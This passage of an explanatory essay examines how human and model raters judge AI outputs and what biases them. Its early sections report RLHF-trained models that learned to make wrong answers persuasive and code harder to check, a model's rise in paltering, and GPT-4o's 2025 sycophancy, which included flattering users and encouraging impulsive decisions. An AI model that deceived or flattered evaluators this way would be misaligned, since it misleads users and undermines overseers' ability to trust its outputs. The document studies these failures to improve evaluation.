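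The models had learned to make wrong answers look better supported, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. Wen and colleagues also trained models to give correct answers rather than to please a flawed judge. Those models were correct more often and misled people far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than training itself.

Three minutes is far too little time to read 3,700 words carefully. The evaluators could search the passage for a particular claim, but otherwise had little to go on except the argument. The experiment shows what can happen when people have to rely on an impression, but it doesn't show whether they would still have relied on it if they had been given an hour.

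In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-analysed the reading task and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models had no way to recognise one, so training could reward little besides convincing arguments.

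Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer language model, a prompt to reason step by step, and full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They attribute the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy entirely to the missing text, but the change of model or prompt must have mattered too. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, the original pattern didn't return, although accuracy hardly improved.

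Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit on length may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. But they didn't retrain that model, so these problems weaken the programming result without overturning it.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the reward model's information intentionally, because real raters often can't check a long source either. But real raters can at least look things up, as the evaluators in this experiment could. Still, a judge who sees an argument without its source is rating almost purely by impression. Training against that judge produced persuasive wrong answers, whereas training with the source available produced right ones. So the result is more useful as a warning about raters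 who can't check than as an estimate of what RLHF usually does.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared an AI assistant before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, up 48%. In a marketplace scenario, it also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### Which cues do people reward?

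People who vote on comparison websites tend to prefer longer answers. The length coefficient in *Search Arena* is 0.334, which means that an answer one unit longer on a normalised scale would win about 58% of otherwise even votes. The coefficient is less than half as large (0.156) for simple factual questions, so people seem to want length mainly when there is something to explain.

The effect of length is smaller among experts. In *SciArena* (2025), 102 researchers, who each had at least two publications and an hour's training, compared answers to questions about scientific literature. The length coefficient was 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena. Hou and colleagues re-analysed about 12,000 of these comparisons and found no reliable preference for length after adjusting for each answer's citations and for how much content it had that the other answer lacked. Some of the apparent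 preference for length may therefore have been a preference for content. But the same kind of analysis of a second dataset, ResearchQA, which had only 169 comparisons, found that longer answers were more likely to win, by 21.4 percentage points for each standard deviation in length.

These are correlations. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) ran a more direct test by having a language model rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model tended to score answers with them higher (0.36). The reward models' preferences differed from the majority human judgment on about 39% of pairs.

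A reward model may not give a cue the same weight as the raters do. Longer answers often have more content, so raters who reward content will also seem to reward length. The model may learn to reward length itself, and will then overrate padding that the raters would have disliked.

**Formatting.** People seem to like lists. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train these reward models, when only one of the two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. In the rewriting experiment, the reward models picked the version with more structure 89.5% of the time, and people mostly made the same choice. This may be a sensible preference, since a list can make an answer easier to read.

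The evidence that people prefer agreement with the user is more mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work finding that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. But in the rewriting experiment, people chose the more agreeable version only about half the time.

The difference may depend on whose belief the answer agrees with. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that people may reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they share any misconception in it. This would fit OpenAI's experience with an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in 2025, which involved feedback from users as well as hired raters.

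Replacing human raters with language models would not obviously help. In the rewriting experiment, language model judges preferred the more agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time.

**Citations.** Studies of citations seem to contradict one another, as the table shows. The first two rows give coefficients, and the last two give the change in an answer's chance of winning per standard deviation.

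| Data | Raters | More citations | Relevance or diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Search Arena* | The public, 12,652 votes | +0.209 | Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones |
| *SciArena* | 102 researchers, 20,832 votes | +0.039 | Supporting citations helped (+0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt (−0.154) |
| *SciArena*, re-analysed by Hou and colleagues | 12,249 of the researchers' votes | −3.5 points | More diverse sources helped (+1.8 points) |
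| ResearchQA, analysed by Hou and colleagues | PhD-level annotators, 169 comparisons | −6.5 points | More diverse sources helped (+11.7 points) |

The difference is probably due in part to who the raters were. The researchers knew their field's literature, could open the sources, and penalised citations that didn't support a claim. Most visitors to *Search Arena* probably had less reason to check citations. In ResearchQA, people also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

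The rest may come from what each study counted. Hou and colleagues (August 2026) measured the diversity of citations separately from their number. An answer that cites four papers once each is as diverse as one that cites the same four papers twice each, but the second has twice as many citations. Their finding that people prefer "fewer" citations therefore means that people dislike extra citations that add no variety. *Search Arena* did not separate the two, so its visitors may have been rewarding a wider range of sources. A preference for variety wouldn't explain why irrelevant citations helped, and that result is still the best evidence in these studies that a citation can work as an impression cue.

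Experts can also be impressed by numbers. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that people comparing AI-written literature reviews consistently preferred those with more citations. The paper calls this a visual bias, but its main example is a review with only five citations, so few that a careful reader might well reject it for that reason.

### Correcting for a known cue

A developer who knows which cue is distorting the ratings can try to remove it before people see the outputs. *SciArena* did this by converting every answer to plain text in a standard format, which may be one reason its length effect is small. When its raters judged 400 pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time. That is much higher than the 68% in the small retest of personalised answers, though consistent judgments can still be inaccurate.

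Another option is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic, and prove that it changes the trained model as little as possible. They haven't tested it in training. The penalty would also require software that detects when a user is wrong and when a response agrees, and a model could learn to exploit that software's mistakes.

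Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained reward models on extra pairs in which the padded, flattering or vague version was labelled as worse. The reward models then disagreed with people on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%, and did no worse on a standard test of reward models.

All these methods require the developer to identify the cue first. A penalty for length would lower the score of the three-paragraph canal answer, but not the score of a short, confident answer that gave the year as 1859.

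## When is an overall impression the better judgment?

An answer can be poor without containing a mistake. It might address a slightly different question from the user's, or discuss a trivial side effect and a fatal one in the same tone. Checking each sentence may turn up nothing to mark, even though a rater who reads the whole answer and thinks "this doesn't help" would be right. Some of the best evidence that such impressions can be accurate comes from medicine, where researchers can compare experts' judgments with guidelines and patients' later outcomes.

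### Experts who use less information

Reyna argues that people rely more on gist as they gain experience in a field, and usually make better decisions as a result. Experts still take in the details, but they base decisions on simpler distinctions than novices do. In *Physician decision making and cardiac risk*, Lloyd and Reyna (2006) asked students and physicians about nine hypothetical patients at three levels of cardiac risk. The more knowledgeable groups distinguished the levels better while relying on fewer kinds of information. Helm, McCormick and Reyna report in *Expert Decision making* that cardiologists mostly sent patients with chest pain either home or to intensive care, while general physicians more often chose options in between. Reyna's team also followed real emergency patients for a year, and again cardiologists better distinguished high risk from low.

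The same physicians were bad at probabilities. In about a third of their judgments, they rated a patient as less likely to have at least one of two heart problems than to have a particular one of them, which is impossible. In another test, Reyna told 82 physicians that 10% of patients had a disease and that a test for it was right 80% of the time, then asked whether a patient who tested positive had closer to a 30% or a 70% chance of having the disease. Out of 100 patients, 8 of the 10 with the disease would test positive, and so would 18 of the 90 without it, so the chance is 8 in 26, or about 31%. Fewer than a third of the physicians chose 30%, which is worse than the half expected from guessing. If expert raters of AI are similar, a developer can trust their choice of the better answer more than any percentage they attach to it.

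Scoring experts against written rules may also make them look worse than they are. Helm and colleagues describe a study of emergency medical technicians that included cases where the best care broke the official guideline. Experienced technicians outscored novices when the guideline was right. They scored lower when it was wrong because they chose the better care, while the answer key followed the guideline.

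Not all of this evidence is about gist, though. In a 2013 study, airport customs officers and novices decided which of two passengers was more likely to be smuggling drugs. The officers relied mainly on where the flight had come from, while novices tended to weigh several clues. Helm and colleagues take this as a sign that the officers used the bottom-line meaning. But a flight's origin is a specific fact, and the officers may just have learned which fact to look at. An expert on the Suez Canal might likewise check only the year and ignore the other three paragraphs. The study also had no data on who was carrying drugs. The officers scored as more accurate because their ranking of the clues was closer to that of the chief officer with the best record.

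Susan Blalock and Valerie Reyna reviewed 79 health studies in 2016 and found that reasoning from gist was usually associated with better judgments and decisions, although several kinds of bias could distort it. Most such findings are correlations, and people who understand a subject well probably both reason more simply and decide better. A randomised trial with more than 800 adolescents provides stronger evidence, because teaching them the gist of sexual risks ("it only takes once") reduced risk taking more than a control course did. However, the adolescents were making decisions about their own lives, so the result may not apply to raters judging someone else's text.

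Relying on gist also produces errors, and experts can make more of them. When Reyna and colleagues gave intelligence officers problems like the one about the disease that threatens 600 people, the wording swayed the officers more than it swayed college students, and the officers were more confident in their answers. In a study of treatment choices, the wording affected residents and physicians but had no significant effect on medical students. Reyna, Roue and colleagues found in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (2025) that being good with numbers doesn't fully protect people from these biases. But Reyna argues that people who show them often have healthier outcomes, so it may be a mistake to train the biases away.

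Plausible errors are the more serious risk for a rater. *Previous beliefs affect Bayesian reasoning in conditions fostering gist comprehension* describes earlier work in which people estimated probabilities more accurately when the scenario was believable. A rater who judges by gist may miss a believable error, such as a canal's opening wrongly dated to 1859.

### Checklists and global ratings

Medical schools have directly compared the two ways of judging. In many clinical examinations, candidates move between stations where they treat actors or operate on models while an examiner watches. Some examiners use a checklist, which *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* describes as a record of whether the candidate performed each of a set of observable actions. Each task needs its own checklist. Other examiners use a global rating scale to judge broader qualities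 or the performance as a whole.

In 1996, 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training completed an eight-station exam. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then a global scale, while a second surgeon used only the global scale. The global scores were more consistent across stations than the checklist scores and corresponded more closely to the residents' experience. Filling in the checklist first did not improve the global scores. This result is relevant when raters of AI text mark errors before giving a holistic score.

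In a 1999 study, Brian Hodges and colleagues had 14 medical students, 14 residents and 14 experienced family physicians interview actors playing patients. The physicians got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores. The usual explanation is that a checklist gives credit for thoroughness, so an experienced doctor who asks three good questions and stops loses marks for skipping questions that turned out to be unnecessary.

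A short AI answer could lose marks in the same way if raters score it against a list of points that a good answer should mention. In the canal case, the long answer would score higher on a list that included de Lesseps, the canal's length and the reason for building it, while the short answer would score higher if the only item were whether the year is given as 1869. The value of a checklist therefore depends on the items chosen for it, and it can reward padding as easily as a gist impression can.

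Checklists did better in later comparisons. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, the checklist and the overall rating both distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. This may be because it graded each item on a five-point scale instead of recording only whether the physician had done it. But every physician scanned the same healthy person, so nobody had to handle a difficult case. In simulated emergencies with children, *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating* found that raters agreed closely with each other using either format (reliability above 0.9), and that scores on both rose slightly with training.

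By contrast, *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found somewhat better results for broad ratings than for a checklist. Twelve raters assessed 144 residents, and eight raters scored videos of 22 of them again. Agreement between raters on the checklist was poor (0.30 for whether an action was correct and 0.39 for whether it was timely, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was 0.49 for clinical skills on a nine-item scale of broader competencies. Scores on a written knowledge test correlated with the global rating at 0.27 and with the checklist at only 0.14, which could be chance. Both correlations are low, so neither format is a good measure of what a resident knows.

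A systematic review of studies published up to early 2013 found that raters agreed about equally well whether they used checklists or global scales. Checklists distinguished between trainees better than the early studies had suggested, while global scales were more consistent across stations and could be used for many tasks. This undermines both the early claim that global ratings are simply better and the assumption that a list of specific items must be more objective.

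These results apply best to AI raters who know the subject. Nearly all the examiners were clinicians judging skills they had themselves, so the results are weaker evidence about global ratings from crowdworkers with no medical training. Many global scales also describe good and poor performance on each of several qualities, which gives examiners more guidance than raters get from the question "How good is this answer?"

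### When giving reasons makes judgments worse

Asking raters to justify their choices can change those choices. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them. Their ratings barely correlated with the experts' rankings (0.11 on average), compared with 0.55 for students who only tasted and rated the jams.

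In a second experiment, students chose psychology courses after reading descriptions and earlier students' evaluations. Those who analysed their reasons, or rated how much each piece of information affected them, were less likely to pick the courses earlier students had recommended. Rating each piece of information closely resembles filling in an annotation form with a long list of criteria.

Wilson and Schooler propose that people write down reasons that come to mind easily and sound sensible, then adjust their preference to fit. A student who can't describe what makes a jam good might write about how chunky it is and start to care about chunkiness. People in the choice-blindness experiment also produced reasons readily, but they did so after choosing, so the reasons couldn't affect the choice.

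Both experiments used other people's liking as the standard. This matters because which jam is best is not a question of fact, unlike when the canal opened. The jam experts also ranked the jams by scoring separate characteristics such as sweetness and aroma, so analysis evidently works for people who know which characteristics to analyse. In related work, Wilson and colleagues found that explaining an attitude disrupted it mainly in people who knew little about the subject.

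Verbal overshadowing is the other well-known case. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery, and some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face. Of those, 38% picked the robber out of a lineup, compared with 64% of people who had done something else. In 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment. When people described the face shortly before the lineup, as in the original, they were 16 percentage points less likely to pick the robber. When they described it straight after the film and saw the lineup 20 minutes later, the difference was 4 points.

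The effect is therefore real but smaller than it first appeared, and it depends heavily on timing. People who had struggled to describe the face might have remembered it just as well but become more cautious about picking anyone (a stricter response criterion), and picking no one was always an error because the robber was in every lineup. Lineups without the robber would show whether describing a face makes people less accurate or only more cautious.

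Reyna cites a 2009 study by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues as evidence that unconscious thought can beat conscious analysis when a problem has a gist to uncover. A 2015 replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues, with 399 participants, did not support the broader idea that people make better complex choices after being distracted than after deliberating. Their meta-analysis suggested that the earlier positive results came mostly from studies too small to be reliable. Fuzzy-trace theory doesn't depend on this idea, since a person can think consciously about gist.

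Reyna has firmer evidence that details can make judgment worse. People did better on some reasoning problems after the experimenters removed the numbers and waited for people's memory of them to fade. But in those problems the numbers pointed to the wrong answer and the gist to the right one. The opposite is true in the canal case, where removing the number would remove the only evidence.

This suggests being careful about when to ask raters for reasons. A rater who has to say which of two poems is better, and why, may talk themselves into a worse choice. Asking for the choice first and the reasons afterwards would avoid that, though the reasons would then be less likely to improve the choice. For a factual question the danger seems small, because even if "the year is wrong" is the reason that comes to mind most easily, the rater can look it up.

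### Halo and accuracy

The psychologist Kevin Murphy and colleagues argued in a series of papers that when ratings of separate qualities rise and fall together, this is weak evidence that the ratings are inaccurate. By that argument, the correlation of 0.85 between the global rating and the nine-item scale in the emergency care study is weak evidence of careless judgment. In 1989 Murphy and William Balzer combined earlier studies that had measured both accuracy and the usual indicators of rater error, and found that the indicators, including halo, were almost unrelated to accuracy. One reason is that when good qualities go together, as they did in the essays, an accurate rater's scores should too.

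A rater can even become more accurate by letting one quality influence the rating of another. Suppose accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.6 across a set of answers, and a rater gets only a rough impression of each, with as much noise as real information. Both qualities have a variance of 1. If the rater judges accuracy only from the impression of accuracy, the best estimate is half that impression, and the average squared error is 0.50. The best estimate overall also uses clarity:

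estimated accuracy = 0.45 × impression of accuracy + 0.16 × impression of clarity

| How the rater judges accuracy | Error if the qualities correlate at 0.6 | Error if they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| From the impression of accuracy alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| From both impressions, weighted as above | 0.45 | 0.56 |

If this rater judges clarity in the same way, the two sets of ratings will correlate at 0.79, above the true correlation of 0.6. A researcher who knew the true correlation would correctly conclude that the rater had a halo problem. Yet these ratings are more accurate than those of a rater who judged each quality separately, whose ratings would correlate at only 0.30.

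The rater's weights are right for ordinary answers, in which clear writing goes with knowing the subject. When that link is missing, as in the last column, the same weights make the ratings worse than if the rater had ignored clarity. The rater would have no way of noticing, because the individual answers wouldn't look any different.

The halo effect also does more harm when a developer wants to know what is wrong with an answer. A rater who marks a clear but false answer "fairly accurate" may still rank most pairs correctly, but the developer can't use the accuracy ratings to find false answers, which was the reason for asking about accuracy separately.

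### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh some of its testers' impressions of a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, against its measurements. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company checked the new version. It ran automated evaluations and safety tests. It gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks".

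The automated evaluations looked good and users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. Some testers worried about the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks did not include an evaluation for it. OpenAI went ahead and finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on Monday.

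OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measures. It has since committed to blocking a launch on such qualitative signals even when user tests look good. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was favoring the metrics over the vibe checks. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic, noting that it is hard to work out what is wrong with a strange model and that relying on a hunch feels risky when so many other signals look fine.

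Much of the measurement was also gist, since a thumbs-up records little more than an overall impression, so this was not simply a case of gist beating measurement. The disagreement was between the impressions of users, who were each reacting to help with their own problems, and those of specialists, who knew how the model was supposed to behave and had talked to it at length.

The amount of conversation a person sees could matter a lot. Suppose the new model is more flattering than the old one by 0.3 of a standard deviation in a typical response. Someone who compares one response from each and picks the more flattering would identify the new model 58% of the time. Someone who forms an impression from 25 responses by each would identify it about 86% of the time, even if they couldn't point to a response that was clearly too flattering. The user tests covered many more conversations, but they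 recorded whether people liked the responses, and people tend to like flattering responses more.

Hindsight may make the testers' remarks look more informative than they were. Helm and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges read about a case and learned how an appeal had ended. When asked which outcome had been most likely on the facts, they favoured the one they had been told about. "Slightly off" probably sounded vaguer the day before the launch than it did a week after it. OpenAI's account also doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier versions that turned out to be fine. If they had objected to half of those versions, their objection to this one would have been weak evidence of a problem.

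### Which impressions to trust

Psychologists who disagree about intuition mostly agree on when people can develop good intuition. As Helm and colleagues summarise it, there must be stable links between what people can observe and what happens next, and people must have a chance to learn those links. Under fuzzy-trace theory, they must also understand why the links hold. A cardiologist who finds out which patients had heart attacks meets these conditions reasonably well. Many AI raters never find out whether an answer they approved was correct, so years of rating could make them faster and more confident without improving their judgment. The researchers who rated answers for *SciArena* had gained their expertise elsewhere, and they did penalise citations that failed to support a claim.

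The kind of fault matters as much as the rater. Tone, relevance and flattery are spread through an output, so an impression of them can build up from many weak signs, as it may have for the GPT-4o testers. An error such as a wrong year is in one place, and the more good material surrounds it, the less it affects the impression. If 19 of an answer's 20 claims are correct, an impression that fairly reflects the whole will be very favourable. Expertise in forming impressions does not fix this, so even a medical specialist has to look at the dose itself to catch one that is ten times too high in an otherwise sound treatment plan.

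Training can also break the link between the impression an answer gives and whether it is correct. People have learned, mostly from human writers, that someone who explains something clearly and confidently usually understands it. RLHF can reward clarity and confidence in wrong answers too, which moves a model's outputs towards the last column of the table above. Even experienced readers can be misled, as happened to the teachers and editors who misjudged a model's arguments after RLHF.

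This affects favourable and unfavourable impressions differently. Suppose that after such training, 95% of good outputs and 80% of bad ones impress a rater. A favourable impression is then almost useless as evidence of quality, because good outputs produce it only 1.2 times as often as bad ones. Bad outputs produce an unfavourable impression four times as often as good ones, so it is a strong reason to look for a fault. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on good outputs seldom making raters uneasy. A developer can check that by recording every version or answer that made a tester uneasy, including the ones that turned out to be fine.

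## Does asking raters to recall specific behaviour reduce bias?

Raters can form an impression of a model before they see its work, for instance if someone tells them it is the best on the market. In 1975 the organisational researcher Barry Staw found that such information changes what people report even about their own work. Sixty students worked on a financial puzzle in groups. After 30 minutes, Staw told some groups that they had done quite well and others that they had not, regardless of their actual results. Members of the "successful" groups then rated their own performance and their group's interaction more favourably. Another 60 students, who only read and listened to a description of a group, gave similarly slanted ratings, as Moody (2005) recounts in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias*.

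When people hear that a performance was good or bad, they describe the behaviour behind it to match. Psychologists call this performance-cue bias. *Attribution of the 'causes' of performance* repeated Staw's experiment and found almost exactly the same effect in newly formed groups. It also included students who had worked together for 12 weeks and presumably knew how their group behaved, but this experience reduced the effect of the false feedback less than the researchers had expected.

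Staw was mainly concerned with surveys. If members of successful teams report good communication, they may be describing what happened or assuming that a successful team must have communicated well. AI developers who survey users have the same problem. Users whose code worked may report that the AI assistant asked sensible questions, whether or not it did.

Moody combined 43 samples, totalling 4,013 participants, and found that people who had heard good news about a performance rated it more favourably than people who had heard bad news. The size of the bias depended on when people heard the news, whom they were rating, the type of rating form, whether the behaviour was good or bad, and whether the raters had been trained. The delay between watching and rating did not significantly affect the bias, so raters may be biased even if they rate straight away. In some earlier studies that Moody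 discusses, the news had very little effect on raters who had watched plenty of relevant behaviour.

How to reduce the bias depends on how it arises. If good news changes what raters notice, they can't recall the details they missed, whatever they are asked afterwards. But if they noticed the details and the news only affects how they answer, a better question might help.

### Memory strength and response criterion

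A checklist can separate these possibilities if half of its items describe things that never happened. A hit is a "yes" to something that did happen, and a false alarm is a "yes" to something that didn't. A common method assumes that the rater truly remembers whether an item happened in a proportion Pr of cases. In the rest, the rater guesses, and says "yes" with probability Br. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are then:

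H = Pr + (1 − Pr)Br

F = (1 − Pr)Br

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives Pr = H − F, which measures memory strength. The second equation gives Br = F/(1 − Pr), which measures the response criterion. A Br of 0.5 is neutral. A higher value means the rater says "yes" too readily, and a lower one means the rater is strict. An answer based only on familiarity counts as a guess, even if the rater doesn't feel that they are guessing.

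Evans (2002), in *Using a source monitoring technique to reduce the effects of performance expectations*, applied this method to psychology students. Evans reports 223 students, although the group sizes add up to 224. The students watched a 14-minute video of five men building a bridge from ropes and planks to get themselves and a box across some water. Before the video, Evans told some students that experts had ranked the men in the 90th percentile, and told the others the 10th.

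After the video, everyone went through a list of 40 behaviours. Twenty had occurred in the video and 20 were invented, with 11 effective and 9 ineffective behaviours in each set. One of the real behaviours was a man carefully explaining to the others where to put their feet, while an invented one was each man volunteering for a specific task.

Before they saw the list, about half the students spent four and a half minutes on source-monitoring training, which taught them to tell remembering from knowing. Someone who remembers meeting a person at a party can picture the conversation or where they stood. A professor might be certain of having driven to a conference years ago but recall nothing about the trip, which counts only as knowing. Evans told the trained students to answer "yes" only if they remembered the behaviour rather than just knew of it. The other students spent the same time writing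 about why people work.

| Raters | Told the group did | Behaviour | Hits (H) | False alarms (F) | Memory strength (Pr) | Criterion (Br) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Well | Effective | .68 | .23 | .45 | .45 |
| Untrained | Badly | Effective | .45 | .09 | .36 | .15 |
| Untrained | Well | Ineffective | .57 | .22 | .34 | .37 |
| Untrained | Badly | Ineffective | .72 | .41 | .31 | .62 |
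| Trained | Well | Effective | .54 | .11 | .43 | .21 |
| Trained | Badly | Effective | .44 | .08 | .36 | .14 |
| Trained | Well | Ineffective | .48 | .19 | .28 | .27 |
| Trained | Badly | Ineffective | .47 | .23 | .24 | .31 |

Untrained raters who expected a good group falsely remembered 23% of the good behaviours that never happened, compared with 9% for those who expected a bad group. For bad behaviours that never happened, the figures were 22% and 41%.

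For good behaviour after praise, memory strength is .68 − .23 = .45, and the criterion is .23/(1 − .45), or about .42. The table lists the criterion (Br) as .45 because Evans calculated it for each student and then averaged the results. After criticism, memory strength is .36 and the criterion is .09/.64, or about .14.

Memory strength can't explain the difference in false alarms. If criticism had lowered memory strength to .36 but left the criterion at .42, false alarms would have risen to .64 × .42, or 27%, because raters with weaker memories have to guess more often. False alarms actually fell to 9%, so raters must have become much less willing to say "yes" to good behaviour.

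Evans's statistical tests support this. Praise and criticism pushed the criterion in opposite directions for good and bad behaviour, and the effect was very large. They did not affect memory strength in this way. Raters who had heard praise remembered both good and bad behaviour slightly better, so their better memory can't have made the group look better.

### Reporting only what one can picture

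Trained raters reported 11% of the invented good behaviours after praise and 8% after criticism. Suppose the checklist score were the number of good behaviours reported minus the number of bad ones. Untrained raters would have given the same video an average score more than seven points higher after praise than after criticism. Among trained raters, the difference would have been a little under two points.

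The training made raters stricter mainly about behaviours that matched what they had heard. It roughly halved Br for these behaviours (from .45 to .21 for good behaviour after praise, and from .62 to .31 for bad behaviour after criticism). Br hardly changed for good behaviour after criticism, which untrained raters were already reluctant to report. This suggests that untrained raters had been filling gaps with whatever fitted their expectations, and that the training mostly stopped them from doing so.

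The training did not eliminate the bias completely. Trained raters still recognised 54% of the good behaviours that had actually occurred after praise and 44% after criticism. Evans writes that praise or criticism had no significant effect on how many real behaviours trained raters recognised, but this difference is significant by the thesis's own threshold. The journal version, *Source-monitoring training* (Martell and Evans, 2005), describes the bias more carefully as reduced and "often eliminated".

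In a 1981 study that Evans describes, M. C. Rush and L. L. Beauvais encouraged people to rate only the items they were confident about, and still found the bias. People can be as sure of something that only feels familiar as of something they can picture, so confidence doesn't distinguish the two. The same is presumably true for someone reviewing an agent's work.

Trained raters also missed more of what had really happened. After criticism, they recognised 47% of the real bad behaviours, compared with 72% for untrained raters. The trained raters' memory strength was also slightly lower. The training therefore changed how people used their memories but didn't make them any better at telling real behaviours from invented ones, at least in this experiment.

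Whether the training is worth its drawback depends on what a developer wants to know. Half the behaviours on the list were real, so the rates in the table can also be used to calculate the chance that a particular answer was right. When untrained raters who had heard praise reported a good behaviour, it had happened about 75% of the time (.68 out of .68 + .23). Training raised this to 83%. For reports of bad behaviour, training raised the figure only from 64% to 67% among raters who had heard criticism, and left it at about 72% among those who had heard praise.

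Trained raters' denials were also less reliable. After criticism, 41% of the bad behaviours they denied had really happened, compared with 32% for untrained raters. So the training would make comparisons between two models with different reputations fairer, but Evans's results give little reason to use it to find mistakes. A person overseeing an agent can usually check a false report against the log, but a mistake they fail to report may never be investigated.

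Trained raters had to answer "no" to anything that was merely familiar, which is part of the problem. A form could instead let them mark such items as "seems familiar, needs checking". Hansbrough, Lord and colleagues tried something similar in studies of leadership ratings (*Do You Remember?*). Raters indicated for each answer whether they remembered an event or only knew the answer in general, and this greatly reduced how much their liking for the leader influenced their ratings. In another of the six studies, encouraging raters to rely on memories of particular events reduced false alarms.

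Hansbrough and colleagues also argue that the wording of a question affects which kind of memory people use. "Helps" is more likely to remind people of a time the leader helped, while "helpful" prompts a general description of the leader's character. By the same reasoning, "Did the agent ask before it deleted files?" should be a better question than "Was the agent careful?" The answer would also show the developer what to fix. Hansbrough makes a similar point about human leaders in Carrier Management (2026), but the team was still collecting data on whether specific feedback helps people improve.

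Kumkale and Önal (2022) ran the other main test of the training in *Effectiveness of source-monitoring training in reducing halo error and negativity bias*. They showed 126 people video segments of an instructor, supposedly recorded over a school year. Trained participants rated the instructor's performance more accurately than untrained ones, with less halo error and less negativity bias (the tendency to give bad behaviour too much weight). Memory tests suggested that trained participants relied more on specific memories, while untrained participants relied on general impressions.

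The gain in accuracy may be compatible with Evans's results, because Evans measured whether people could recognise individual behaviours, while Kumkale and Önal also measured the accuracy of people's performance ratings. A rater who stops counting vague memories could rate more accurately without remembering more. The new study therefore makes the training look more useful for scoring than Evans's experiment alone would suggest. However, it isn't a wholly independent test, because Richard Martell, who guided Evans's thesis, supplied research materials for the new study.

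### Listing behaviour before rating

Another approach is to have raters recall details before they judge. Baltes (1996), in *Removing performance cue effects in evaluative ratings*, tried the simplest form of this, asking some raters to recall whatever behaviour they could. It didn't reduce the bias. Raters recalled more good behaviour if they had heard that the performance was good, and more bad behaviour if they had heard that it was bad.

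That finding complicates the claim that the bias has nothing to do with memory. News about a performance can affect which details people recall, even if it hardly affects whether they recognise a detail on a list. But the bias in what Baltes's raters recalled did not explain the bias in their ratings, and the recognition results again suggested that the response criterion was responsible.

In structured recall, raters list good and bad behaviour under separate headings, so someone who expects an excellent performance still has to try to think of faults. Baltes and Parker (2000) developed the method in *Reducing the Effects of Performance Expectations on Behavioral Ratings*. In Moody's account, raters listed the behaviour they had observed for each aspect of performance they were about to rate. This made them rely less on what they had heard about the performance.

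Baltes and Parker compared structured recall with a warning. They explained the halo effect to another set of raters, showed them one example of ratings with the effect and one without, and encouraged them to consider strengths and weaknesses instead of relying on an overall judgment. These raters were less accurate than those who had received no help. The warning apparently left them to work out for themselves which parts of their impression to distrust, whereas structured recall gives raters a specific task.

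Most later research used the method against stereotypes, which can slant ratings much as news about a performance can. In *Reducing the effects of gender stereotypes on performance evaluations*, 247 students rated male or female professors after reading descriptions of their work. Students with traditional views of women rated the female professors less accurately and more negatively, but not if they had first done structured recall. Baltes, Bauer and Frensch (2007) found in *Does a structured free recall intervention reduce the effect of stereotypes* that structured recall also reduced the effect of racial stereotypes on ratings of Black men as managers.

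Baltes and colleagues ran a second study to find out why structured recall works. The results fit the idea that it changes how strong a memory has to be before people retrieve it. That would make it similar to source-monitoring training, which changes how strong a memory has to be before people report it. Neither method seems to work by improving raters' memory.

Anderson, Ahmad and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of three strategies to reduce the influence of bias*, tested both methods on evaluations of female leaders. Both worked better than a third approach, error management. However, all three were less effective for raters with more implicit bias. If the same is true of people who rate AI outputs, a developer could see a good average result even though the most biased raters had hardly changed.

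The largest trial of structured recall found no benefit. In *Efficacy Of A Structured Free Recall Intervention To Improve Rating Quality*, Sirabian (2017) randomly assigned 408 people to structured recall, frame-of-reference training or no training, in groups of 136. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly in halo or accuracy. Boris Baltes, who had co-developed the method, supervised the thesis, so hostility to the method or ignorance of the procedure is unlikely to explain the result.

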